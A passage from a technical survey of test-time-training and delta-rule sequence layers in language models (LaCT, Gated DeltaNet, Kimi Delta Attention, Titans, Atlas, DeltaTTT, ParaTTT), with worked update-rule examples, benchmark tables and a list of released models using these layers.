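In LaCT language models, all tokens in a chunk read the weights left by the previous chunk, and the layer then makes one update with the summed gradient of the whole chunk. If the layer updated first, each token would have access to later ones. To cover earlier tokens in the same chunk, the layer adds softmax attention over a sliding window at least as long as a chunk. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that the last chunk of a text needs no update. Tokens in the first chunk read the learned initial weights, so a text that fits into one chunk involves no useful inner optimization.

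The inner model is larger than in TTT-MLP and uses a design called SwiGLU, common in the feedforward parts of language models. It has three matrices:

f(k) = W₂[SiLU(W₁k) ∘ (W₃k)],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors component by component and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and suppresses large negative ones. In the model with three billion parameters, each block holds about 7.1 million fast weights, 18 times as many as the DeltaNet used for comparison. In the largest configuration, fast weights made up 40% of the model.

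LaCT's inner loss is −f(k)ᵀv rather than the squared error. This is the objective behind the additive write, with a neural network f in place of the matrix. For W₂, the gradient is −v times the transposed hidden vector (the vector in square brackets), so the update is an additive write that does not depend on what W₂ already returns, although the updates to W₁ and W₃ do depend on W₂. Like its linear version, this loss has no minimum, so the layer rescales the weights to their previous lengths after every update.

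With so few updates, each one can be more elaborate. The best language models used Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others published in 2024 for ordinary training. The gradient matrix g can be factored as g = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthogonal directions and the diagonal matrix S gives the strength of each. Muon replaces g with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. If a gradient would change the weights by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, Muon changes them by about 1 along both. This may keep frequent patterns in a chunk from outweighing rare ones. Because Muon also roughly fixes the size of each update, the learned step sizes control only how much each token counts relative to the rest of its chunk.

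Muon requires fifteen additional matrix multiplications for each weight matrix. For matrices of size 768, these take less compute than processing the chunk only if it has more than about 1,280 tokens, so Muon would be impractical with mini-batches of 16.

### What LaCT gained

Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 760 million and three billion parameters on texts of 32,768 tokens. They gave the recurrent baselines the same sliding-window attention as LaCT. The table shows how often the larger models found a single fact (a "needle") hidden in texts of different lengths, averaged over three tests. It also shows how many tokens per second each processor handled in training.

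| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 91.2% | 4,100 |
| Gated linear attention | 99.3% | 53.0% | 27.7% | 13.3% | 5,000 |
| DeltaNet | 96.9% | 74.5% | 48.6% | 28.4% | 5,100 |
| LaCT with momentum | 97.1% | 78.5% | 55.3% | 40.6% | 4,900 |
| LaCT with Muon | 98.1% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 48.0% | 4,300 |

Momentum means that each update also includes a fraction of the previous ones. At 4K, the attention window covers nearly the whole text, so longer texts are a better test of the memory. On those, LaCT with Muon clearly beat the other recurrent models, but at 32K it found the needle about half as often as the transformer. On harder tests with several needles or queries, it averaged 21.2% at 32K, against 14.8% for DeltaNet and 43.0% for the transformer. At 4K, it averaged 48.8% on these tests, behind DeltaNet's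 61.9%.

Large chunks alone did not improve language modelling. When Zhang and colleagues gave LaCT a linear memory the same size as gated linear attention's, it performed worse, probably because text has no natural division into chunks. It outperformed gated linear attention only with a larger, nonlinear memory and the Muon optimizer. In separate comparisons, larger memories helped consistently, and a nonlinear memory outperformed a linear one with more weights. Chunking is thus useful mainly because it makes a larger memory and a better optimizer practical.

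The final version of the paper, presented at ICLR (Zhang et al., 2026), adds common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, on which the three-billion-parameter models all averaged between 49.8% and 52.8%. These scores are weak evidence about the inner loop because most such questions fit into the first chunk, which the model processes before any update.

LaCT suits images and video better, because a picture or a group of frames is a natural chunk. A LaCT model processed 48 pictures of an object in 1.4 seconds, compared with 16.1 seconds for full attention, and then rendered new views of almost the same quality. Zhang and colleagues also adapted a video generator with 14 billion parameters to use LaCT. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) extends the method to scenes that change over time.

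Coarse updates have another drawback for text. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens, then tested whether they could find a needle in longer ones. The published LaCT design found it in 81.0% of cases at 4K, 37.4% at 8K and 3.0% at 16K. This test is harder than the one above, where the models had trained at full length. But another model that also works in chunks, and has separate momentum and decay settings for every token, reached 95.4% at 8K. Replacing those settings with one average per chunk reduced its score to 6.8%, about the level of sliding-window attention alone.

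## Delta-rule layers in large language models, 2024 to 2026

Delta-rule layers were slow to train at scale until 2024, when a new algorithm could compute many corrections at once. Since then, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI have put these layers into some of the largest openly available language models.

### Computing many corrections at once

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, started by rearranging the rule. Multiplying out W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ gives

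W ← W(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The multiplication erases, and the last term writes. If k has length one, the multiplication scales whatever W returns for k by 1 − β and leaves its output for orthogonal keys alone. After many tokens W contains a long product of such matrices, and the obvious way to compute it creates a full matrix for every token.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by keeping vectors instead. If W starts at zero, it is always a sum of one outer product per token, u₁k₁ᵀ + … + uₜkₜᵀ, where

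uₜ = βₜ[vₜ − u₁(k₁ᵀkₜ) − … − uₜ₋₁(kₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)].

The subtracted terms add up to what the memory currently returns for kₜ, so uₜ is the scaled error. A delta-rule layer is therefore linear attention with the corrected values uₜ in place of the original values. In the earlier example with overlapping keys a and b, u is 1 at a and −0.6 at b, which again gives W = (0.64, −0.48).

Each u still depends on all the earlier ones, so the algorithm splits the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. Within a chunk of r tokens, the product of the erasing matrices also reduces to a few vectors:

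(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ) … (I − βᵣkᵣkᵣᵀ) = I − w₁k₁ᵀ − … − wᵣkᵣᵀ.

The w's follow the same formula as the u's, with k in place of v. If W₀ is the memory at the start of the chunk, the memory at its end is

W₀ + (u₁ − W₀w₁)k₁ᵀ + … + (uᵣ − W₀wᵣ)kᵣᵀ,

where the u's are those of a chunk that starts with an empty memory. Neither the u's nor the w's depend on W₀, so a graphics processor can compute them for all chunks simultaneously, mostly with matrix products. Only the handover of W from one chunk to the next remains sequential. For a text of 32,768 tokens and chunks of 64, that is 512 steps instead of 32,768.

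The result is exact, whereas test-time-training layers that use mini-batches compute several errors from the same outdated weights. The shortcut works because the memory is linear and the loss is a squared error, so every step multiplies W and then adds to it. A gradient step on a neural-network memory does not have this form.

Yang and colleagues used this algorithm to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It had lower perplexity than Mamba and gated linear attention, and did better on common benchmarks. They also tried hybrids with sliding-window attention in every other layer or full attention in just two layers, and both kinds outperformed a strong transformer.

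### Adding a forget gate

The delta rule changes one association at a time. When a text switches to a new subject, a DeltaNet cannot quickly discard everything it stored about the old one. Decay can do this, but it weakens every association equally. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

W ← αW(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

The layer computes a gate α between 0 and 1 from the current token. It multiplies the memory W by α and then takes a delta step on the result. An α near 0 clears most of the memory, and an α near 1 gives almost the ordinary delta rule. Suppose W = (1, 5) and the value at the key (1, 0) changes to 3. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, W first shrinks to (0.5, 2.5), and the delta step then makes it (3, 2.5). The memory now holds the new value exactly, but the unrelated value has halved.

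Yang and colleagues compared models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding a single item in a long text. Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, has a gate but no delta rule. These are the percentages of correct answers at 4,000 tokens:

| Model | Pass-key | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (gate only) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule only) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

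Combining the gate with the delta rule helped most on the number-retrieval task, though at 8,000 tokens Gated DeltaNet still found the number only 29.6% of the time. On the pass-key task, the gate reduced accuracy somewhat, plausibly because it discards stored information.

Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI introduced with its Kimi Linear model in 2025, has a separate forget rate for each component of the key. With these rates on the diagonal of a matrix D, the update is

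W ← WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ.

In the example, rates of 0.5 and 1 would shrink only the first number, so W would go from (1, 5) to (0.5, 5) and then to (3, 5). *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that equal rates give Gated DeltaNet again and that a single β still controls the strength of the correction.

Some newer designs separate erasing from writing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) cites two, Gated DeltaNet-2 and Erase-then-Delta Attention. A layer that erases at one address and writes at another no longer takes a gradient step on the squared error of a single key-value pair, although its designers may have started from such a step.

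### A step that cannot overshoot

Long keys can make a delta step overshoot, which is why Schlag and colleagues rescaled them. Longhorn, a layer that Liu and others published in 2024, avoids the problem by solving a small optimization problem exactly. In a simplified form with a single β, the new memory is the W that minimizes

‖W − W₀‖² + β‖Wk − v‖²,

where W₀ is the old memory. The first term penalizes changes to the memory, and the second penalizes a wrong output for the current key. Setting the gradient to zero gives

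W = W₀ + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This looks like the delta rule, except that the error on the right is the one that remains after the update. To find it, multiply both sides by k and rearrange, which gives

v − Wk = (v − W₀k) / (1 + β‖k‖²).

Substituting this back in yields an ordinary delta step from the old memory,

W = W₀ + ε(v − W₀k)kᵀ,  ε = β / (1 + β‖k‖²).

Longhorn's step size ε shrinks enough as the key gets longer that no choice of β makes the update overshoot. With β = 1 and a key of length 3, the plain delta rule would multiply the error by 1 − 9 = −8, whereas Longhorn multiplies it by 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The formula is also the recursive least-squares step of the original mesa-layer, with its matrix R reset to β times the identity at every token. Longhorn solves each token's problem exactly, but because of this reset it keeps no record of how the current key overlaps with earlier ones.

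Dividing the step size by the squared length of the key has a similar effect. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) prove that with this normalization every step lowers the current token's loss if β lies between 0 and 2. They add that the guarantee does not cover the total loss over a text or the loss used in ordinary training.

They also question which pair the memory should learn, which is a design choice even when the inner objective is a squared error. Delta-rule layers normally bind a token's value to the same token's key. But a memory meant for prediction should learn to return the new token's value from the previous token's key, because that key was available when the prediction was due. Their layers, which use this pairing, were competitive in language modelling and did better on addition problems longer than those in training.

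### Parity and the uses of overshooting

Some tasks require a memory to track a changing state. The simplest is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One bit of memory is enough if each 1 flips it and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

A delta-rule memory with a single number, W, can track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. W starts at 1, and every token has k = 1 and v = 0, so each update multiplies W by 1 − β. The layer sets β = 0 for a 0 and β = 2 for a 1. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, W becomes −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final minus sign indicates an odd number of ones.

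This solution is unavailable when β is between 0 and 1, as in the original DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. On a run of 1s, the layer repeats the same update, W ← cW + d, with c zero or positive. Each change in W is c times the previous change, so W keeps moving in one direction or stops, whereas parity flips with every additional 1. An additive memory (c = 1) can count the 1s, but the count grows with the string, and a later part of the network would have to distinguish counts as close as 1,000 and 1,001.

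For a key k of length one, the matrix I − βkkᵀ scales the direction of k by the factor 1 − β, which is the matrix's eigenvalue in that direction. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh mention that letting β range up to 2 allows negative eigenvalues and enables DeltaNet to track state, a result they credit to Grazzi and others (2024) and Siems and others (2025).

Larger matrices can follow more complicated changes. With β = 2 and v = 0, the key (1, −1, 0)/√2 swaps the first two entries of W, turning (5, 7, 9) into (7, 5, 9). A second step with the key (0, 1, −1)/√2 swaps the last two, which gives (7, 9, 5). Together the two steps cycle all three entries by one place. A single erasing matrix cannot do this, because it changes W along only one direction and the cycle changes W along two. DeltaProduct, the layer that Siems and others proposed in 2025, therefore takes several delta steps per token, each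 with its own key, value and β. The extra steps require more computation per token. Later work on expressive power includes *Complex KDA* (2026), which concerns Kimi Delta Attention.

State tracking complicates the optimizer interpretation because, at least for tasks like parity, a better inner optimizer makes a worse layer. At β = 2 the update reverses the sign of the error but keeps its size, so the squared error does not change. In the parity example W is either 1 or −1 and the target is 0, so the inner loss stays at ½ however long the string is. The update has the form of a gradient step, but the layer solves the task because the step is too long to reduce the loss. Longhorn, which solves its one-token problem properly, always scales the error by a positive factor and so cannot flip the bit this way.

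### Which released models use these layers

Large models with delta-rule layers usually combine them with softmax attention. Most are also mixtures of experts, in which each token activates only some of the feedforward networks.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Delta-rule layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 2025 | up to 2.9 billion | own variant, every sequence layer |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion, 3 billion active | Gated DeltaNet, 36 of 48 layers |
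| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | 397 billion, 17 billion active | Gated DeltaNet, 45 of 60 layers |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion, 16 of 896 experts active | Kimi Delta Attention, apparently 3 of every 4 layers |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion, 6 billion active | Gated DeltaNet, combined with sparse attention |

RWKV-7, from an open-source project, is the only model in the table without softmax attention, and it is by far the smallest. Its update generalizes the delta rule by using separate forget rates and step sizes for different components.

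Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was an early large-scale test of delta-rule layers. NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture* describes a model with 48 layers, every fourth of which uses full attention. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Next builds on a faster MoE architecture* (2025), Alibaba claimed more than ten times the speed of its earlier Qwen3-32B on inputs over 32,000 tokens. The company also reported that the general-use version performed nearly as well as its 235-billion-parameter flagship. But Qwen3-Next activates only 3 billion parameters per token, so the sparse experts probably account for much of the speedup.

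Qwen3.5 kept the same ratio. Its 60 layers form 15 blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer, according to Google's *Systems Engineering Playbook*. Each delta-rule layer has 64 memory matrices of 128 by 128, or about a million numbers in total, however long the text is.

According to The Decoder's report on the release of Qwen3.5, Alibaba measured the model generating text 8.6 times as fast as the much larger Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which activates 22 billion parameters per token, is a fairer comparison. Qwen3.5 was about 3.5 times as fast as that model at the shorter length and about 7 times as fast at the longer one. Sparse experts reduce the work per token by the same amount at any length, so the larger advantage at the longer length probably comes from the change in attention.

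Such figures also depend on how mature the software is. Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers made the same Qwen3.5 model 3.1 times as fast at generating text and 4.7 times as fast on workloads that mostly involve reading text.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the largest model confirmed to use delta-rule layers. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A diagram in Kimi's announcement appears to show three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each softmax attention layer. The announcement reports a gain in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5 times over the previous model, K2. This figure combines the effects of the new attention, new connections between layers, sparser experts and better training data, so it doesn't show how much the delta rule contributed.

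The same problem affects Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released as a preview of its Qwen4 architecture. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary of the technical report, the base model used about a ninth of the training computation of Qwen3.7-Plus, beat it on 8 of 14 benchmarks and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the others. But Alibaba had also changed the residual connections, the embeddings and the training optimizer.

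There is less evidence about Qwen4 itself. Alibaba released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model on 4 December 2026, as IT之家 reported in *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. An AI-generated summary of the launch post in SnipVote's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026) lists Gated DeltaNet among the model's components. That would match the August preview, but an AI-generated summary is a weak source.

Delta-rule layers work in very large models, and two major developers kept using them in later releases. The best evidence of the layers' own benefit is still the controlled comparisons of models with about one billion parameters, because the record on larger models does not measure that benefit separately.

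### Why some full attention remains

A matrix with 128-dimensional keys can store at most 128 arbitrary associations. A long text contains far more facts than that, so the layer can keep only some of them, and it must select these without information about later questions. Full attention keeps the keys and values of every token, so it can retrieve a phone number or a variable name from anywhere in the text. This fits its clear lead on recall in von Oswald and colleagues' comparison.

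Only some layers of a hybrid network need this ability. If three layers in four have a memory of fixed size, the stored list of keys and values shrinks by about three quarters. Alibaba reported that using Gated DeltaNet in 75% of layers and standard attention in 25% improved both performance and efficiency, according to Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen3-Next, una nueva generación de modelos de IA eficientes*. The earlier result with only two full-attention layers likewise suggests that the mixture can improve performance as well as efficiency.

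Because some attention layers remain, total computation still grows with the square of the text's length. This may be why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines its recurrent layers with sparse attention, which attends to only selected tokens.

### How developers describe the layers

Both 2024 papers on DeltaNet state that the delta rule is one step of stochastic gradient descent on a squared error, taken while the model is in use. RWKV-7's developers refer to "in-context learning rates". Product announcements use other terms. Kimi's post presents Kimi Delta Attention as one of two changes meant to "improve how information flows across sequence length and model depth". NVIDIA says Gated DeltaNet processes long texts without forgetting what matters, and Google describes a recurrent memory that follows the delta rule.

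These descriptions are accurate, and there is no sign that anyone is hiding an optimizer. The equations can be explained without using that word. *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* (Dborin, 2026) derives the same update from simple requirements on the memory, starting with softmax attention and changing one thing at a time. A company can therefore deploy a layer that takes a gradient step at every token and regard it purely as a more efficient form of attention.

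Identifying a built-in optimizer requires checking the model's update rule, which is possible for Kimi K3 and the open Qwen models but not for every model in use. For example, Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without weights, and had published no technical report or model card when TecAdmin described it in *Qwen4-Max Released*.

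## Learned memory modules with richer inner optimizers, 2025 to 2026

The delta-rule layers in the Qwen and Kimi models use a matrix as memory and update it with one plain gradient step per token. A group at Google Research instead added more techniques from ordinary neural-network training to the inner loop, including momentum, weight decay and more advanced optimizers. The resulting memories can hold more and forget selectively, but they are slower to train, and it is harder to tell which of their parts contribute to performance.

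### Titans: surprise, momentum and decay

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) starts from the idea that people remember surprising events best. Its memory module is a small neural network with the squared-error objective of a test-time-training layer, and the paper treats the gradient of this loss as a measure of surprise. For a linear memory, the gradient grows with the error, so there is no surprise when the memory already returns the correct value for a key. This differs from surprise at the next word, because the whole network may predict a word easily while one layer's memory has a large error on that word's value vector.

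The update has two equations, written here with η for the step size as before:

Sₜ = mₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the momentum, and m sets how much of it carries over to the next token. The factor α is a forget gate, as in Gated DeltaNet. The layer computes m, η and α from the current token.

Even without momentum, a linear version of Titans differs slightly from Gated DeltaNet because it measures the error before the memory decays. In the earlier example, W = (1, 5) and the value at the key (1, 0) should change to 3. With α = 0.5 and a full step, Gated DeltaNet gives (3, 2.5). The Titans rule computes an error of 2 and adds it to the halved memory, which gives (2.5, 2.5), so the value at the key is 2.5 instead of 3.

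Momentum continues the memory's earlier writes but does not store later tokens any more strongly. This differs slightly from the reason Behrouz and colleagues gave for adding it, which was that gradients can become very small after a few surprising tokens, so the memory might miss important information that follows. Suppose a linear memory starts at zero and receives the key (1, 0) with the value 4, where η = 0.5, m = 0.5 and there is no decay. W becomes (2, 0). If the next tokens have the key (0, 1) and the value 0, their own gradients are zero, but momentum moves W to (3, 0), then (3.5, 0), and on towards (4, 0). With η = 1, the first write would already be exact, and momentum would push the stored value to 6, then 7, and on towards 8 unless the layer set m to zero.

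The researchers also removed parts of the module one at a time:

| Version of the memory module | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 92.68% |
| Linear memory instead of a deep one | 28.49 | 85.34% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 90.28% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.12% |
| No decay | 29.04 | 85.60% |

The convolution mixes neighbouring tokens when the layer computes keys, values and queries, and is separate from the inner optimizer. Removing it raised perplexity more than replacing the neural network with a matrix did. The optimizer's parts and the deeper memory mattered more for long contexts. Training slows down roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the memory.

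### Three ways of adding attention

Titans models combine this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text. They also place a few learned vectors, called persistent memory, at the start of the input, and these are the same for every text.

In the "memory as a context" design, the model splits the text into segments. It retrieves vectors from the memory built from earlier segments and puts them in front of each new segment, so that attention can use both. The output of attention then updates the memory, so attention filters what the memory stores. "Memory as a gate" runs the memory and sliding-window attention side by side and combines their outputs with a learned gate. "Memory as a layer" sends the text through the memory and then attention, as most hybrid models do.

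The largest models had 760 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. The last column shows the average score on eight tests of language prediction, common sense and reasoning.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6% |
| Test-time-training layer | 24.17 | 49.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6% |
| Titans memory without attention | 20.04 | 51.5% |
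| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4% |
| Titans, memory as a context | 19.93 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as a gate | 18.61 | 52.5% |
| Titans, memory as a layer | 19.07 | 50.9% |

(The paper reports an average of 47.3% for the test-time-training layer, but the eight scores in that row average 49.4%.) The improvement over Gated DeltaNet is modest when both have attention, but it looks much larger on long texts. In a search for a number hidden in 16,000 tokens, the Titans memory alone succeeded 80.2% of the time and the context version 97.4%, against 5.4% for DeltaNet and 4.4% for the test-time-training layer. This comparison omits Gated DeltaNet, the strongest recurrent baseline in the language tests. Gated DeltaNet scored 29.6% on the same kind of task at 8,000 tokens in its developers' own tests, and the Titans memory reached 93.4% at that length, so a real gap seems likely.

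Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. In one of the two comparisons, they fine-tuned Titans on the task. Of the competing models, they describe only the small ones as fine-tuned.

### Atlas: fitting a window of tokens

A Titans memory computes each new gradient from the current token alone. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replace this with a loss over the last c tokens:

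γ₁‖f(k₁) − v₁‖² + … + γ_c‖f(k_c) − v_c‖²,

where the weights γ, which depend on the input, let the layer ignore some of the tokens. They call a gradient step on this sum the Omega rule. With c = 1 it is the delta rule, and with c equal to the whole text the objective is that of the original mesa-layer, apart from the penalty on large weights.

A window of c tokens lets each key-value pair correct the memory up to c times before it drops out. With the two overlapping keys, a linear memory taking full steps holds (0.64, −0.48) after storing the value 1 at a = (1, 0) and then the value 0 at b = (0.6, 0.8). This matches the delta rule, because the reading at a was still correct when b arrived. If both pairs are still in the window at the next token, and that token has nothing to store, the layer computes an error of 0.36 at a and corrects it, which changes the memory to (1, −0.48). Reading at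 a then returns 1 and reading at b returns 0.216, so the total squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.05. The window also makes overshooting easier. At full step size, three tokens in the window with the same key of length one would multiply the error by −2, so the steps have to be smaller.

Atlas also enlarges the keys by adding products of their components. Using all products of up to two components expands a 64-dimensional key to 2,145 dimensions, which raises the maximum number of arbitrary associations a linear memory can store from 64 to 2,145. The memory matrix needs proportionally more columns, so the number of associations per matrix entry stays the same, but the layer doesn't need larger projections to produce the keys.

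The third change is the optimizer. Like LaCT, Atlas uses Muon with momentum, which Behrouz and colleagues describe as approximating second-order information, or how the gradient changes as the weights change. The approximation is loose because Muon never computes the matrix of key overlaps that the mesa-layer uses in its solution. Muon also works against the idea that more surprising tokens should change the memory more. For a linear memory, a single token and no momentum, the gradient has only one direction, and Muon gives it a fixed strength. A key-value pair with a tiny error then changes the memory as much as one with a huge error, unless the learned step size compensates.

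*ATLAS* reports accuracy above 80% on BABILong with texts of 10 million tokens. It uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test-time training" because the layer clears its memory between texts.

### Hope: a memory that changes its own learning rule

In all these layers, the outer loop fixes the inner learning rule before the network reads a text. *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces an architecture called Hope, in which part of the learning rule also changes during reading.

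Hope has two components. The first is a "self-modifying" version of Titans, which generates its own keys and so changes what it learns from each token. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), this component combines five memories. One stores content, two produce keys and values, and the other two set the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. The second component, the Continuum Memory System, is a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. Blocks that update often can adapt to the current passage, while those that update rarely retain older information. The self-modifying component has a complex learning rule but little capacity, so the blocks supply more capacity with a simple rule.

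In a layer of this kind, training sets the inner objective's starting point and how it may change, rather than fixing the objective itself. The text then determines how it changes. This makes the layer harder to keep stable, because a memory that sets its own step size could overshoot. *VisionHOPE*, which adapts the self-modifying part to images, reports that the unconstrained update created a stability barrier, and adds a scheme to control the step size.

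### Two schemes for ordering the layers

By 2025 there were so many update rules that researchers looked for a common description. *Test-time regression* (2025) describes a sequence layer as fitting a function from keys to values by regression, then evaluating it at the query. Different ways of minimizing the regression error give the different layers, including nonparametric ones such as softmax attention.

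MIRAS, the framework in *It's All Connected* (2025), adds an explicit account of forgetting. In its general form, the new memory should have a low value of

ℓ(W; kₜ, vₜ) + R(W, Wₜ₋₁),

where ℓ is the inner objective (MIRAS calls it the "attentional bias") and R penalizes departures from the old memory. With a squared error for ℓ and squared distance for R, the exact minimum is Longhorn's update. Designers can vary either term. Moneta, one of three new layers in the paper, raises errors to a power p other than 2. An error of 10 produces a gradient 100 times as large as an error of 0.1 when p = 2, and 10,000 times as large when p = 3, so the choice of p determines how strongly rare large errors dominate the memory.

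The table combines the two schemes. "Squared error" refers to the current pair unless it says otherwise.

| Layer | Memory model | Inner objective | Forgetting | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | list of all pairs | squared error, weighted by similarity to the query | none | exact solution for each query |
| Linear attention | matrix | −vᵀWk | none | gradient step |
| Gated linear attention | matrix | −vᵀWk | learned decay | gradient step |
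| DeltaNet | matrix | squared error | only by overwriting | gradient step |
| Gated DeltaNet | matrix | squared error | learned decay | gradient step |
| Longhorn | matrix | squared error plus distance from old memory | only by overwriting | exact solution for each token |
| MesaNet | matrix | squared error over all tokens | learned decay | conjugate gradients |
| TTT-MLP | two-layer network | squared error | only by overwriting | gradient steps in mini-batches |
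| LaCT | SwiGLU network | −f(k)ᵀv | rescaling of weights | Muon, once per chunk |
| Titans | neural network | squared error | learned decay | gradient steps with momentum |
| Moneta | neural network | error to the power p | learned decay | gradient step |
| Atlas | neural network on enlarged keys | squared error over a window | learned decay | Muon with momentum |

The first row shows how little it takes to get into such a table. For a given query q, *ATLAS* writes attention's output as the vector y that minimizes

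exp(k₁ᵀq)‖v₁ − y‖² + … + exp(kₜᵀq)‖vₜ − y‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the softmax average, so the claim is correct. But every weighted average minimizes a weighted squared error, including a class's average exam mark. Both schemes help in finding new designs, but they show only that a layer's equations have the form of an optimization.

### The difficulty of training deep memories

A neural network can represent more complicated relations between keys and values than a matrix can. In October 2026, two papers examined why this advantage is hard to use when a text is read only once.

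In *DeltaTTT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) took keys and values from a trained attention model and fitted both a matrix and a two-layer network to them. After one pass through the data, the matrix could have the lower error. The network's advantage appeared only with further passes, which are normally impractical in a sequence layer.

They also compared two versions of LaCT with about 550 million parameters. One computed each chunk's gradient from the current memory, as usual. The other computed every gradient at the initial weights, regardless of what the memory had already learned. Across three tests, the second version found hidden facts 37.9% of the time on average, against 28.3% for the first. It did better by 46 points on the easiest test but worse by 12 and 5 points on the two harder ones, so taking account of earlier writes may still help when the task is difficult.

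DeltaTTT, their own layer, avoids joint training of the two layers in the memory. If A and B are the two matrices and φ is the nonlinearity between them, the update is

A ← A + α(v − Ak)kᵀ

B ← B + β(v − Bh)hᵀ, with h = φ(Ak),

where h uses the old A in the default version. Each matrix learns by the delta rule to return v, the first from the key and the second from the first one's output. Fast DeltaNet code can therefore compute both. These are two steps on two separate losses, and they generally differ from a gradient step on the error of the whole memory. DeltaTTT found 50.5% of the hidden facts when it replaced LaCT's memory, compared with 72.4% for full attention, and trained almost as fast as DeltaNet.

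Much of the improvement came from weights that do not change during reading. In the same setting, a plain DeltaNet found 25.0% of the facts, and making its starting memory trainable was enough to raise this to 40.5%.

*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary gradient step on the whole memory and aims to compute it faster. It starts with a guess at the gradients in the memory's hidden layer for every token at once, whereas mini-batches use outdated weights. If those gradients were known, the weights would follow a linear recurrence, which existing code can compute in parallel. The algorithm computes the weights that follow from the guess, then the gradients those weights would produce, and moves the guess most of the way towards them. The exact token-by-token result is a fixed point of this procedure.

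Two rounds are normally enough for training. At 4,096 tokens, two rounds matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's mini-batches in 1/32 of the time, and a full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP. Training was still about three times slower than with linear memories. At 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT had a WikiText perplexity of 15.21, against 15.78 for Gated DeltaNet and 15.04 for a transformer. It was better than Gated DeltaNet at finding facts in texts of 4,000 tokens and slightly worse at 16,000 and 32,000. Each configuration was trained only once, and the comparisons do not match computation or memory size.

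A more faithful inner optimizer did not help on every test. Training the smaller model with five rounds instead of two improved recall at short lengths, but perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, worsened from 26.93 to 28.44. Accuracy in finding facts at 32,000 tokens fell from 16.0% to 5.8%. Adding rounds after training to a model trained with two also made it gradually worse. The slow weights seem to adapt to the approximation they train with.

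### One memory for all layers

*Universal Test-Time Training* replaces the usual separate memory in each layer with one pool of small LaCT-style networks that all layers read and write. A router selects one network for each attention head and token. At the end of each chunk of 4,096 tokens, the model combines the gradients from all layers into one update. An early layer can then read what a late layer wrote during the previous chunk, which separate memories do not allow.

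In models with 124 million parameters, sharing raised average accuracy on a set of retrieval tests from 12.8% to 15.5%, with gains at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In models with 760 million parameters, the average rose from 25.7% to 27.9%, but only because accuracy on the 4,000-token tests rose by almost nine points. Texts of that length fit into the first chunk, so the memory's updates cannot explain the gain. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the shared memory did slightly worse than separate ones. Beyond 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of every model with a fixed-size memory fell to the level its attention window alone would give.

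The paper also measures how much the updates help ordinary prediction. Stopping the smaller model from writing to its memory raised the loss on later chunks by 0.008, or less than 1% in perplexity. Sharing was more clearly useful for generating new views of objects, where only the memory connects one picture to the next. In this task, blocking the last layer's writes from reaching the third layer damaged the images more than blocking any other route.

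### Replications and disputed baselines

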